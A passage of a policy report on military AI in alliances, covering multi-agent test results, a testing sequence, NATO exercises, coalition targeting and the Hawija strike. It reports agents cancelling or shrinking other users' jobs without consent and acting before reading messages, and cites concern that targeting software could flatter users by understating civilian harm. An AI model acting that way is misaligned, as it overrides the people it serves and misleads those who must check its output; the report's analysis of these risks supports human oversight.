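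*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the conditions of an alliance by giving each user a separate agent. The study tested up to five models from three developers in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times per arrangement, and compared these teams with a single agent serving everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with agents that could message one another.

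| Setting and measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs on a shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% |
| Software repairs competing for shared test machines (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent clinic bookings, with facts spread over several calls (share of patients handled successfully) | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, which covered group orders and travel bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

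Larger teams left more of the work undone. As the number of researchers sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82 to 25 percent. Agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

In the group orders, agents also acted before reading their messages. The request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had read it in only 47 to 67 percent. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73 percent succeeded, versus about 45 percent on a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order helped very little, although a lead had greatly improved the sharing of the computing budget. Clinic teams instead needed clearer instructions, which raised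 Opus 5's success across all clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

Neither study involved soldiers, secrets or an enemy, and the researchers deliberately created conflicts between goals or users. Many allied systems also have trained officers between pieces of software, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an allied system would fail. The kinds of failure are more useful to testers, because allies also share computers, keep urgent facts in different national systems and act on incomplete messages. Testers can look for agents that stop contributing, take another country's resources or commit to a plan before reading a warning.

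The remedies are harder to transfer to an alliance. An agent that served every ally would have to read every ally's secrets, so few members could see its answers. Governments are also unlikely to let a foreign engineer rewrite their software. They might accept a safety lead who can disconnect any part of the joint system, though disconnecting it could stop a failure without repairing it.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that AI teams, especially larger ones, tended to average expert and non-expert views instead of giving the expert more weight. An alliance whose unequal models vote on an answer could lose much of the benefit of its best one. But this averaging also made the teams harder for a hostile agent to mislead, so the allies should test both effects before they choose a voting rule.

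### A test sequence for the border system

Kapusta and colleagues divide assurance into preparing for it, establishing it and maintaining it. The table adapts that process to Alder, Birch and Cedar. Its division of responsibility is a suggestion, since Kapusta and colleagues let each organisation set its own roles and pass marks.

| Step | Evidence | Who is responsible | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
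| 1. Define the use | A written list of targets, terrain, weather, users and acceptable error rates | The joint commander, with all three governments' consent | The allies cannot agree on the use or on who answers for failures |
| 2. Test each part | Error rates on pictures the developers have never seen, and a list of known weaknesses | The part's owner, using a separate test team | A part exceeds its error limit, or its owner will not describe the test conditions |
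| 3. Test the combination | Results from the first picture to the finished plan, including errors that detectors share | One safety lead for the whole system | Scores or labels disappear, or shared errors exceed the limit |
| 4. Remove links and Alder | The same exercise under jamming, then without any of Alder's servers or data | The safety lead, with Birch's and Cedar's commanders | Old reports look current, or staff do worse than without AI |
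| 5. Approve a fixed configuration | A list of every model, version, setting and message format in the test | The joint commander for the whole, and each country for its own networks | Any installed part differs from the list |
| 6. Monitor | Regular checks of alerts against what was really there, and records of changed conditions | Each country for its users, and the safety lead for the combined record | Correct alerts fall below the agreed share |
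| 7. Retest after updates | The old tests, plus new ones for whatever changed | The country that made the change, then the safety lead | The system fails a test that it used to pass |

The third step takes many trials. The allies need about 300 runs in a row without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that such errors occur in fewer than one run in a hundred. Few armies can stage 300 live exercises, so most runs have to be simulations. A US Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) recommends extensive simulation alongside live testing, as well as tests in which people try to deceive the system.

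Testing the system without Alder shows whether the others can manage with what remains. Birch's eight chips may keep the system running, but Birch's officers could have far more reports to sort by hand. The test should also restore the links, because when Cedar's delayed reports arrive, Birch's server may count an old sighting as a second launcher.

The fixed configuration matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. If the system has five parts and each has three versions in service, engineers can build 243 systems, and testing one is not enough to approve the other 242. During a war, the allies may have to replace a part before they can finish every test. They could agree in advance on a shorter emergency test and on an expiry date for any approval based on it.

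Monitoring needs a threshold at which people will act. If about 32 of every 100 alerts are normally right and crews find only 15 right in a sample of 100, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The British directive requires commanders to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Officers who review proposed strikes may catch some errors first, but they cannot see the vehicles that the detector missed.

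Allies should test old skills as well as new ones after each update, because a model that learns to recognise one vehicle can get worse at recognising another. Retesting also gives them another chance to catch a corrupted update. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can do well in tests and fail six months into service. It also finds that Britain has yet to turn its monitoring and reassurance requirements into concrete contract terms. When an ally buys from a private supplier, the contract should cover access to performance records and the cost of retesting.

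### What CWIX tests

NATO's CWIX exercise covers part of the third step by checking whether data standards, interfaces, software and procedures work across borders. The NATO Joint Force Training Centre, which hosts the exercise, says participants "try-fail-fix and try again". A failed test at the June exercise is useful if engineers repair the fault before an operation.

The 2026 tests ranged from weather data to targeting. The EU's diplomatic service checked that its command systems followed Federated Mission Networking standards and that its encryption worked with other participants' systems (EEAS, 2026). *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) reports that Swiss specialists connected simulations to other countries' systems and tried NATO's data labels.

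NATO gives no overall pass rate, and the only recent figure seems to come from NRDC-GR (2026), a NATO headquarters in Greece, which successfully completed 595 of its 677 assigned tests, or 88 percent. The headquarters does not say whether the other 82 failed or never took place, and one team's result may not be typical. The total number of tests is also uncertain. NCIA (2026) reported more than 25,000 on the day before the exercise ended, while the host and the command in charge later reported more than 30,000.

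A pass rate also might not measure whether the shared intelligence is accurate. *Danish intelligence platform passes NATO's coalition data sharing exam*, an account by the defence company Terma, describes a NATO test of intelligence sharing in which at least two other countries must confirm that they received the data correctly, and auditors check the evidence. This is a demanding test of the connection, but a report that mistook a lorry for a missile launcher could still pass, because the receiving countries confirm only that the report arrived intact.

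The public accounts of CWIX 2026 do not report false-alarm rates for AI models, any measure of the errors that models share, or whether a model's answers stayed reliable after an update or after its strongest contributor left. NATO may test some of this in private, but it planned Maven's 2025 appearance at CWIX only as a demonstration.

NATO could add such tests without starting again. One country's simulator could create a scene with a known number of vehicles, and the other countries' systems would have to find them. Engineers could then score the final picture as well as the messages. NATO's largest exercises are another possible setting. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) reports that the centre is building Maven into them. Exercise writers know where they placed the imaginary enemy, so they could compare those positions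 with what Maven shows a commander. Simulated scenes may be easier than real ones, so engineers would still need to confirm a good score with real recordings.

### Checking an ally's model without its secrets

Cedar has the hardest job in the second step. Lack of computing power wouldn't stop it from checking a small detector, since one chip can process 10,000 pictures in less than a second. But for the planning tool, one large comparison of plans would occupy Birch's server for almost a week, and Cedar has no such server. A proper check would repeat the comparison with several scenarios and after each update.

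Test pictures are even scarcer. Suppose Cedar has 50 pictures of the new launcher that nobody used in training, and the model finds it in 45. The measured rate is 90 percent, but with so few pictures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. Alder may have thousands of suitable pictures and refuse to release them because they would reveal what its satellites can see. Another good reason to withhold them is that developers might train on them, and a high score would then no longer show that the model can handle new pictures.

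Under mutual recognition, Cedar would accept Alder's test results instead of repeating the tests. This is fast and costs almost nothing. NATO members could do something similar with Spain's security evaluation of Amazon's cloud. But one country's approval is a poor guide to how well a system will work in another, since the same detector was right 84 percent of the time on Alder's range and 32 percent on Cedar's border. Cedar should ask for the error rates and the conditions behind them, then calculate how often the detector would be right under its own conditions.

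Under British rules, the official responsible for AI in each part of the Ministry of Defence must be satisfied that foreign models and data meet British policy. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major defence organisation has now appointed such an official. If secrecy prevents full access, staff may use other ways to understand the system well enough. Another country's test records could therefore serve as evidence, but its certificate would not be enough on its own. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI, because the official "should", rather than must, check the recipient's intended use as far as possible. The ministry calls the directive that sets these rules an aiming point, since many of the supporting tools were still in development.

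American rules could supply some of the records that allies need. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for earlier testing, covers unexpected behaviour and whether users' trust in a system matches its performance. An ally could ask for test results on both subjects. NATO has no public equivalent to make such records comparable across all its members, and its planned certification standard would cover developers' methods more than a model's accuracy.

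A shared test centre would let small members use equipment and specialists they could not afford alone. It could also test the combined system, which mutual recognition between national laboratories cannot do. Stanley-Lockman favoured starting with existing national sites but thought joint ones might be the best technical choice. When Stanley-Lockman's paper appeared in 2021, the Five Eyes already had a common test programme, and the United States had begun negotiating another with Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

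NATO's counter-drone exercise in May 2026 shows how allies can use a temporary shared centre to test their systems together. Forty companies from 11 allied countries, Ukraine and Australia brought more than 60 commercial systems to the Netherlands for live tests, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NATO tests C-UAS tech and concepts ahead of Baltic Trust exercise* (2026). Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026), a company announcement, reports that one Dutch product earned a certificate for connecting to dozens of others. The certificate covers the connections, so a buyer would still need to know how many drones the combined system detected.

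Secrecy limits a shared centre more than equipment does. Under the British directive, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as the data. If the centre's staff come from all 32 members, the centre could never receive many of the most useful models.

The third arrangement gives evaluators restricted access. Cedar's engineers take their 50 pictures to a secure site in Alder, run the model there and leave with the scores. Alder keeps its model, and a sealed computer can keep Cedar's pictures from Alder's staff. The engineers should also take away a digest of the model file, so that Cedar can compare it with the digest of the model Alder later delivers and detect a substitution. British testers had a form of access to Fable before its release.

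For this border system, the allies could accept one another's measurements for ordinary parts, send evaluators to check the secret models, and test the combined system at a shared site. Cedar may not have enough engineers even for that. If five small members each lent two specialists to a common team, they would have ten evaluators and could also pool their test pictures. Alder would have to clear all ten, and a government that refused could be asked to accept a narrower use for its model, such as suggesting where a drone should look next.

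## Supporting strikes when allies' rules on force differ

After Alder, Birch and Cedar approve their border system, it will eventually detect something that one of them wants to destroy. The three governments may disagree about the strike even if they all accept the system's error rates, because each has its own rules on when its forces may kill.

### One target in a coalition

Suppose Cedar's drone photographs a lorry beside a barn and Birch intercepts a call from the lorry's crew. Alder's planning tool then proposes a strike by one of Birch's aircraft. The stages below roughly follow the process that the US-led coalition against the Islamic State used in Iraq and Syria. A commission appointed by the Dutch government described that process in detail (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). The uses of AI are illustrative.

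| Stage | What happens | Where AI can help | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Cedar's drone records the lorry | Marking possible launchers in the video | Cedar can withhold the picture or bar its use for targeting |
| Identification | Analysts combine the picture with the intercept | Finding earlier reports of the same vehicle | Birch can withhold the intercept |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check the law | Comparing weapons and times of day, and spotting nearby homes | The commander can reject the plan, usually on a lawyer's or analyst's advice |
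| National approval | Birch's representative checks the strike against Birch's own rules | Listing the national limits that apply | Birch can refuse to fly |
| Strike | Birch's pilot releases the weapon | Warning that people are approaching | The pilot, if the target is in view and there is still time |
| Assessment | The allies examine the damage | Comparing pictures from before and after | Nobody can undo the strike, but any ally can investigate it |

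In Iraq and Syria, planners estimated civilian casualties from the area that a blast could reach, the population density there, and a factor of 1.0 or 0.25 that depended on the distance from the target:

expected casualties = area × people per square kilometre × casualty factor

With a blast area of 0.02 square kilometres, a density of 400 people per square kilometre from population tables and a factor of 0.25, the estimate would be two. Planners compared the result with a maximum set by political leaders, which in 2015 was zero for both the United States and the Netherlands. AI could repeat the calculation for hundreds of weapons and times of day. But if refugees had doubled the population since the tables were compiled, every estimate would be half what it should be.

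A pilot can sometimes correct such a mistake. In October 2014 a Dutch pilot steered a falling bomb onto waste ground because two unidentified vehicles had appeared near the target. Pilots can do this only with laser-guided bombs, and on planned attacks they often release their weapons from too far away to see civilians. For most planned strikes, national approval is therefore the last real chance to refuse.

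### Vetoes, caveats and the "not for targeting" tag

A national caveat is a limit, declared to the coalition in advance, on how a country's forces or information may be used. Countries in the campaign against the Islamic State could also veto a particular target through an officer called a red card holder. The Dutch red card holder checked each proposed strike against the law of war and Dutch rules, and could ask for it to take place at a different time. When in doubt, the officer had to consult superiors, if necessary in The Hague.

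The Dutch commission found no sign that a red card holder had stopped an attack already under way, but Dutch officers did turn down some targets earlier in the process. One was a chlorine gas plant where a strike might have killed civilians. Before assigning a target, planners asked which countries had restrictions on it, so a veto could keep one country out of a strike without preventing the strike.

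CSET found that coalition staffs have tracked national caveats in spreadsheets. Decision support software could replace these. If twelve countries have 20 caveats each, checking 100 targets a day against all of them takes 24,000 comparisons, which software can do in seconds. It could then show an officer that Birch may strike the lorry but not the barn.

However, software can apply only the caveats that someone has written down. The Dutch commander in Jordan received the limit of zero civilian casualties orally before leaving home. Governments also change their caveats during a war, so someone has to enter each change before the next target comes up.

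A caveat on data is easier to automate. Lubecke of the Maven task force told AFCEA that NATO staff can put the "not for targeting" tag in an image's metadata. Maven's targeting tools then leave the image out, so nobody who handles it has to remember the caveat.

The tag also has to be attached to anything people or software derive from the image. If a detection model finds a lorry in the picture and stores it as a new object without the tag, the lorry's position can reach the targeting tools even though the picture cannot. An analyst who has seen the picture in another application could also type in the position by hand. Allies should test both routes before they rely on the tag.

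### The 2015 Hawija strike

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in the Iraqi town of Hawija where the Islamic State was making car bombs. The warehouses held far more explosives than the planners knew, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Analysts developed the target and a conventional computer program estimated the damage, without using AI.

The strike had met the coalition's numerical limit on expected civilian deaths. American planners first wanted to use five 500-pound bombs, but the risk to civilians was too high. They expected one heavy bomb and five lighter ones to kill one civilian, the site's guard, by day and none at night. The Dutch then moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight. But the estimate excluded secondary explosions, which the American method left to the commander's judgement.

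Dutch officers could not check the intelligence behind the target. Most of it came from the Five Eyes, and the coalition's members had agreed not to question one another's intelligence. The red card holders saw some Five Eyes material once they had to decide on a strike, and occasionally read a document over an American colleague's shoulder. They did not know that the CIA had pointed out the risk to a neighbouring residential area. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija rejected the suggestion that the Americans had withheld this information on purpose, because coalitions normally handle secret sources this way.

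Better staffing might have helped the Dutch, who had no intelligence analyst or lawyer to assist their red card holders at the air operations centre in Qatar. Denmark, which is also outside the Five Eyes, had sent both from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their analyst considered the intelligence too weak. An ally with limited access to intelligence can therefore still use its veto effectively, although nobody can know whether a Dutch analyst would have stopped this strike.

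In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) restated its main conclusion that the intelligence services had failed to notice the explosives. It held that both the American commander and the Netherlands knowingly took a risk, the commander by attacking near homes on limited intelligence and the Netherlands by sending too few specialists. The pilots could not have made up for this. A former defence minister had told parliament that the pilots could abort the mission, but Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports the commission's finding that they had no say.

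Between December 2014 and April 2015, analysts examined 13 sets of images of the site and recorded activity there only three times. AI software that compared many more images might have detected refugees moving into the surrounding buildings, or the tanker lorries that Iraqi sources say arrived shortly before the attack, though it could not have shown what was inside the tankers.

AI could also have made the Dutch position worse. If a system had rated the target "94 percent certain", a red card holder without access to the sources could not have known whether that figure was based on thousands of pictures or on 13. The officer would have had to trust American software as well as American intelligence.

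Software could also perform a simpler check, on the age of the intelligence used for targeting. In a second Dutch strike, in March 2016, the air force killed seven civilians in a university building in Mosul, seven weeks after American analysts had last updated the intelligence. Fighters and their families had apparently lived there earlier. The delay was within the coalition's permitted maximum, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, but seven weeks is a long time in a city at war. Software could show the age of every source and block approval once a source passes a national limit, which a government would still have to set.

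The same article shows how little aerial video can reveal after a strike. In an American review of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found civilian casualties, the aerial video had missed them in 19. AI that assesses damage from the same video will also miss people buried under rubble. US Central Command still considers the Mosul allegation "non-credible", although the Dutch defence ministry has visited the site, interviewed witnesses and accepted responsibility.

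The Netherlands has since committed to having legal and intelligence experts review every strike. It also wants to agree letters of intent with its usual partners, before a coalition forms, on how they will report civilian casualties, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). But the defence minister acknowledged that countries outside the Five Eyes will probably keep depending on others for intelligence.

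### Oktenli's proposal: apply the strictest rule and record it

The coalition had months to decide at Hawija, but an autonomous system could propose an attack faster than a person can properly review it. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) argues that NATO has not agreed what allies should do in that case because it has standardised its machines but not the authority to use them.

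One ally on a shared network may require a person to authorise each attack, while another may let the system attack by itself within an approved area. A third may regard the same attack as self-defence that needs no special permission. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, while American policy permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". NATO's six principles require accountability but do not determine which country's rule applies.

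If such an attack goes wrong, responsibility could fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network. NATO has not decided in advance which of them would be responsible. A cautious ally might learn afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade.

Oktenli therefore wants each country to declare its threshold for using force in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and record which one it used. Allies would also practice handling disagreements in exercises.

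"Most restrictive" has a clear meaning when the rules form a scale. If Alder accepts two expected civilian deaths, Birch one and Cedar none, the limit is none. But suppose Alder accepts some civilian deaths and requires an officer to approve every attack, while Birch lets the system fire by itself as long as it expects no civilian deaths. Neither country is stricter overall, so the system has to satisfy all the rules together:

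strike allowed = allowed by Alder and allowed by Birch and allowed by Cedar

Some rules are hard to put into code. For example, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the two have no common unit. American guidance describes its standard of human judgement as deliberately flexible. Allies also disagree about terms. NATO expert groups have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

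Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common vocabulary for military AI across services, agencies and countries. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* had earlier proposed a technical glossary for the United States and its partners, citing a study that counted 565 policy and ethical risks from military autonomy. A glossary would help governments declare their thresholds, but officers would still have to judge what is excessive. A log can also miss problems, as at Hawija, where it would have recorded that the planners met a limit of zero expected deaths.

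The proposal's most obvious drawback is delay. Suppose the lorry will leave the barn in ten minutes, and detection and review take four. Three governments that each need three minutes to approve the strike would finish three minutes too late if they decided one after another, but with three minutes to spare if they decided at the same time. No procedure helps if one officer has to wait an hour for a minister, so governments would have to delegate the decision or accept that some targets will escape.

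The rules need an exception for self-defence. A crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the most cautious ally to agree, and few governments would give up the right to protect their own troops. But allies would then disagree about what counts as an attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A stricter threshold for firing might have saved them, but if the missile had been real, the resulting delay could have killed the battery's crew.

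Critics of Oktenli can reply that commanders already settle such conflicts. In Iraq, each country applied its own rules to its own aircraft, and planners assigned each target to an ally whose rules allowed the strike. Unlike a common threshold, this lets a cautious member decline a strike without stopping the others. Applying the strictest member's rules to everyone might also push more permissive members to fight outside the shared network, where the cautious ones would have no influence.

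Oktenli answers that a commander may have no time to decide. NATO's targeting procedure has deliberate decision points, while autonomous systems exist partly to act faster than such a procedure allows. This is a good argument about defence against drone swarms but a weak one about planned strikes, which can take weeks to prepare. Even for swarms, a commander decides in advance what the system may attack. Oktenli also accepts that the problem is "not yet a live crisis".

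The most workable approach is probably to apply the strictest rule among only the countries contributing to a particular attack, with an agreed exception for self-defence. A country that supplies a picture could set conditions on its use, as the "not for targeting" tag already allows. It is worth recording which rule applied and who approved each attack, because investigators would otherwise have to rely on people's memories.

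### When supplying intelligence or software brings legal responsibility

A country that drops a bomb is responsible for its own conduct, even if an ally chose the target. Whether the ally shares responsibility depends mainly on Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and would also be breaking the law by committing the act itself. In 2007 the International Court of Justice treated this as a rule of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

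The supplier of intelligence for an attack is responsible only if the attack was unlawful and the intelligence contributed significantly to it. Civilian deaths alone do not make the supplier responsible, because a mistaken strike may be lawful if the attacker took all feasible precautions.

Lawyers disagree mainly about what the supplier must have known or intended. The commission's official commentary requires the assisting state to intend to facilitate the unlawful act. Many lawyers think this is too demanding because governments rarely want their allies to break the law. They think knowledge should be enough, and some would count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

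Suppose Alder gives Cedar a detection model and then learns from the model's logs that Cedar keeps striking civilian lorries without checking the alerts. If the law requires only knowledge, Alder takes a serious legal risk by continuing to send updates. If the law requires intent, Alder can argue that it only meant to help Cedar find launchers. Monitoring an ally's use of a model makes the model safer but also makes it harder for the supplier to plead ignorance. When a private company sells the software, the company's government is not automatically responsible for the sale.

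Governments may have a further duty under the Geneva Conventions, which require them to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as forbidding a state from helping a partner if it expects the partner to use that help for violations. The United States rejects such a broad reading.

Some governments set conditions on sharing intelligence without waiting for lawyers to agree. In August 2015 the Netherlands adopted a procedure to keep its tactical intelligence from contributing to possible violations in the campaign against the Islamic State. Britain reportedly stopped supplying intelligence on boats in the Caribbean for similar reasons. An alliance could write such conditions into its data labels, but a government could not tell from a label whether its partner's next strike would be lawful.

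### Can people check AI recommendations in time?

These safeguards all assume that somebody can recognise a bad recommendation before approving it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that this will always be possible. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. The memo attributes this lack of scrutiny to the belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. But the software has already selected and ranked the options by the time an officer sees them.

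In the memo's example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list, and new intelligence then suggests the target is about to move. The software proposes a strike by a nearby aircraft carrying a bomb with a larger blast, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer have to decide whether the target is worth the extra risk. They can read the new estimate at once, but the target may leave before they can check the evidence behind it.

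People may also trust software too much or question it less when it confirms what they expect. Officers who stop doing the analysis themselves can lose the skill to check the software's output. The software may make this worse by giving users the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm. The IAPS memo notes that researchers have seen the technical failures in experiments with frontier models. That makes them plausible in targeting software, but the memo does not measure how often officers would miss them.

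In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, although a survey of the public is weak evidence of how officers would behave in a war.

The 2026 war with Iran shows the pace reviewers may face. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in this operation.

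A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each may have had a longer review, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. If each target needed half an hour of one person's time, the day's list would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large force can provide that many people, but a small ally may not be able to. The Netherlands at first had one red card holder in Qatar, who worked about 16 hours a day without a day off. If that officer had received 50 of the thousand targets, each would have had about 19 minutes of review.

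Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promised during the war that people would always make the final decision to shoot. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio 2026). Cooper and the critics may both be right, because a person can make the final decision without having time to check the evidence.

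On the first day of the war, an alleged American strike on an Iranian girls' school killed more than 160 civilians, most of them children. Just Security's article on Mosul reports early indications that the attackers had used old maps that still showed the school as part of a military site. The article does not attribute the mistake to AI. Satellite pictures had shown a wall between the school and the site since 2016, so a reviewer with a recent picture and a few minutes could probably have caught the error.

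There is less evidence on coalitions. The United States fought the Iran campaign alongside Israel, and CSET counts it as a coalition operation, but there appears to be no public account of an ally using a national veto over a target that Maven recommended. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that allied forces used AI to combine sensor data during the live-fire exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, but an exercise puts no civilians at risk and gives officers less reason to refuse.

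IAPS recommends naming one accountable person for each attack that involves AI, and having people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Such careful review will be hard at a thousand targets a day, so allies need to know how much time a useful review takes. They could find out by planting 40 false targets among 400 real ones in an exercise, giving some red card holders two minutes for each target and others twenty. If those with two minutes approved 15 of the false targets and those with twenty approved three, each government could use these results to decide how many targets a day its officers may approve.
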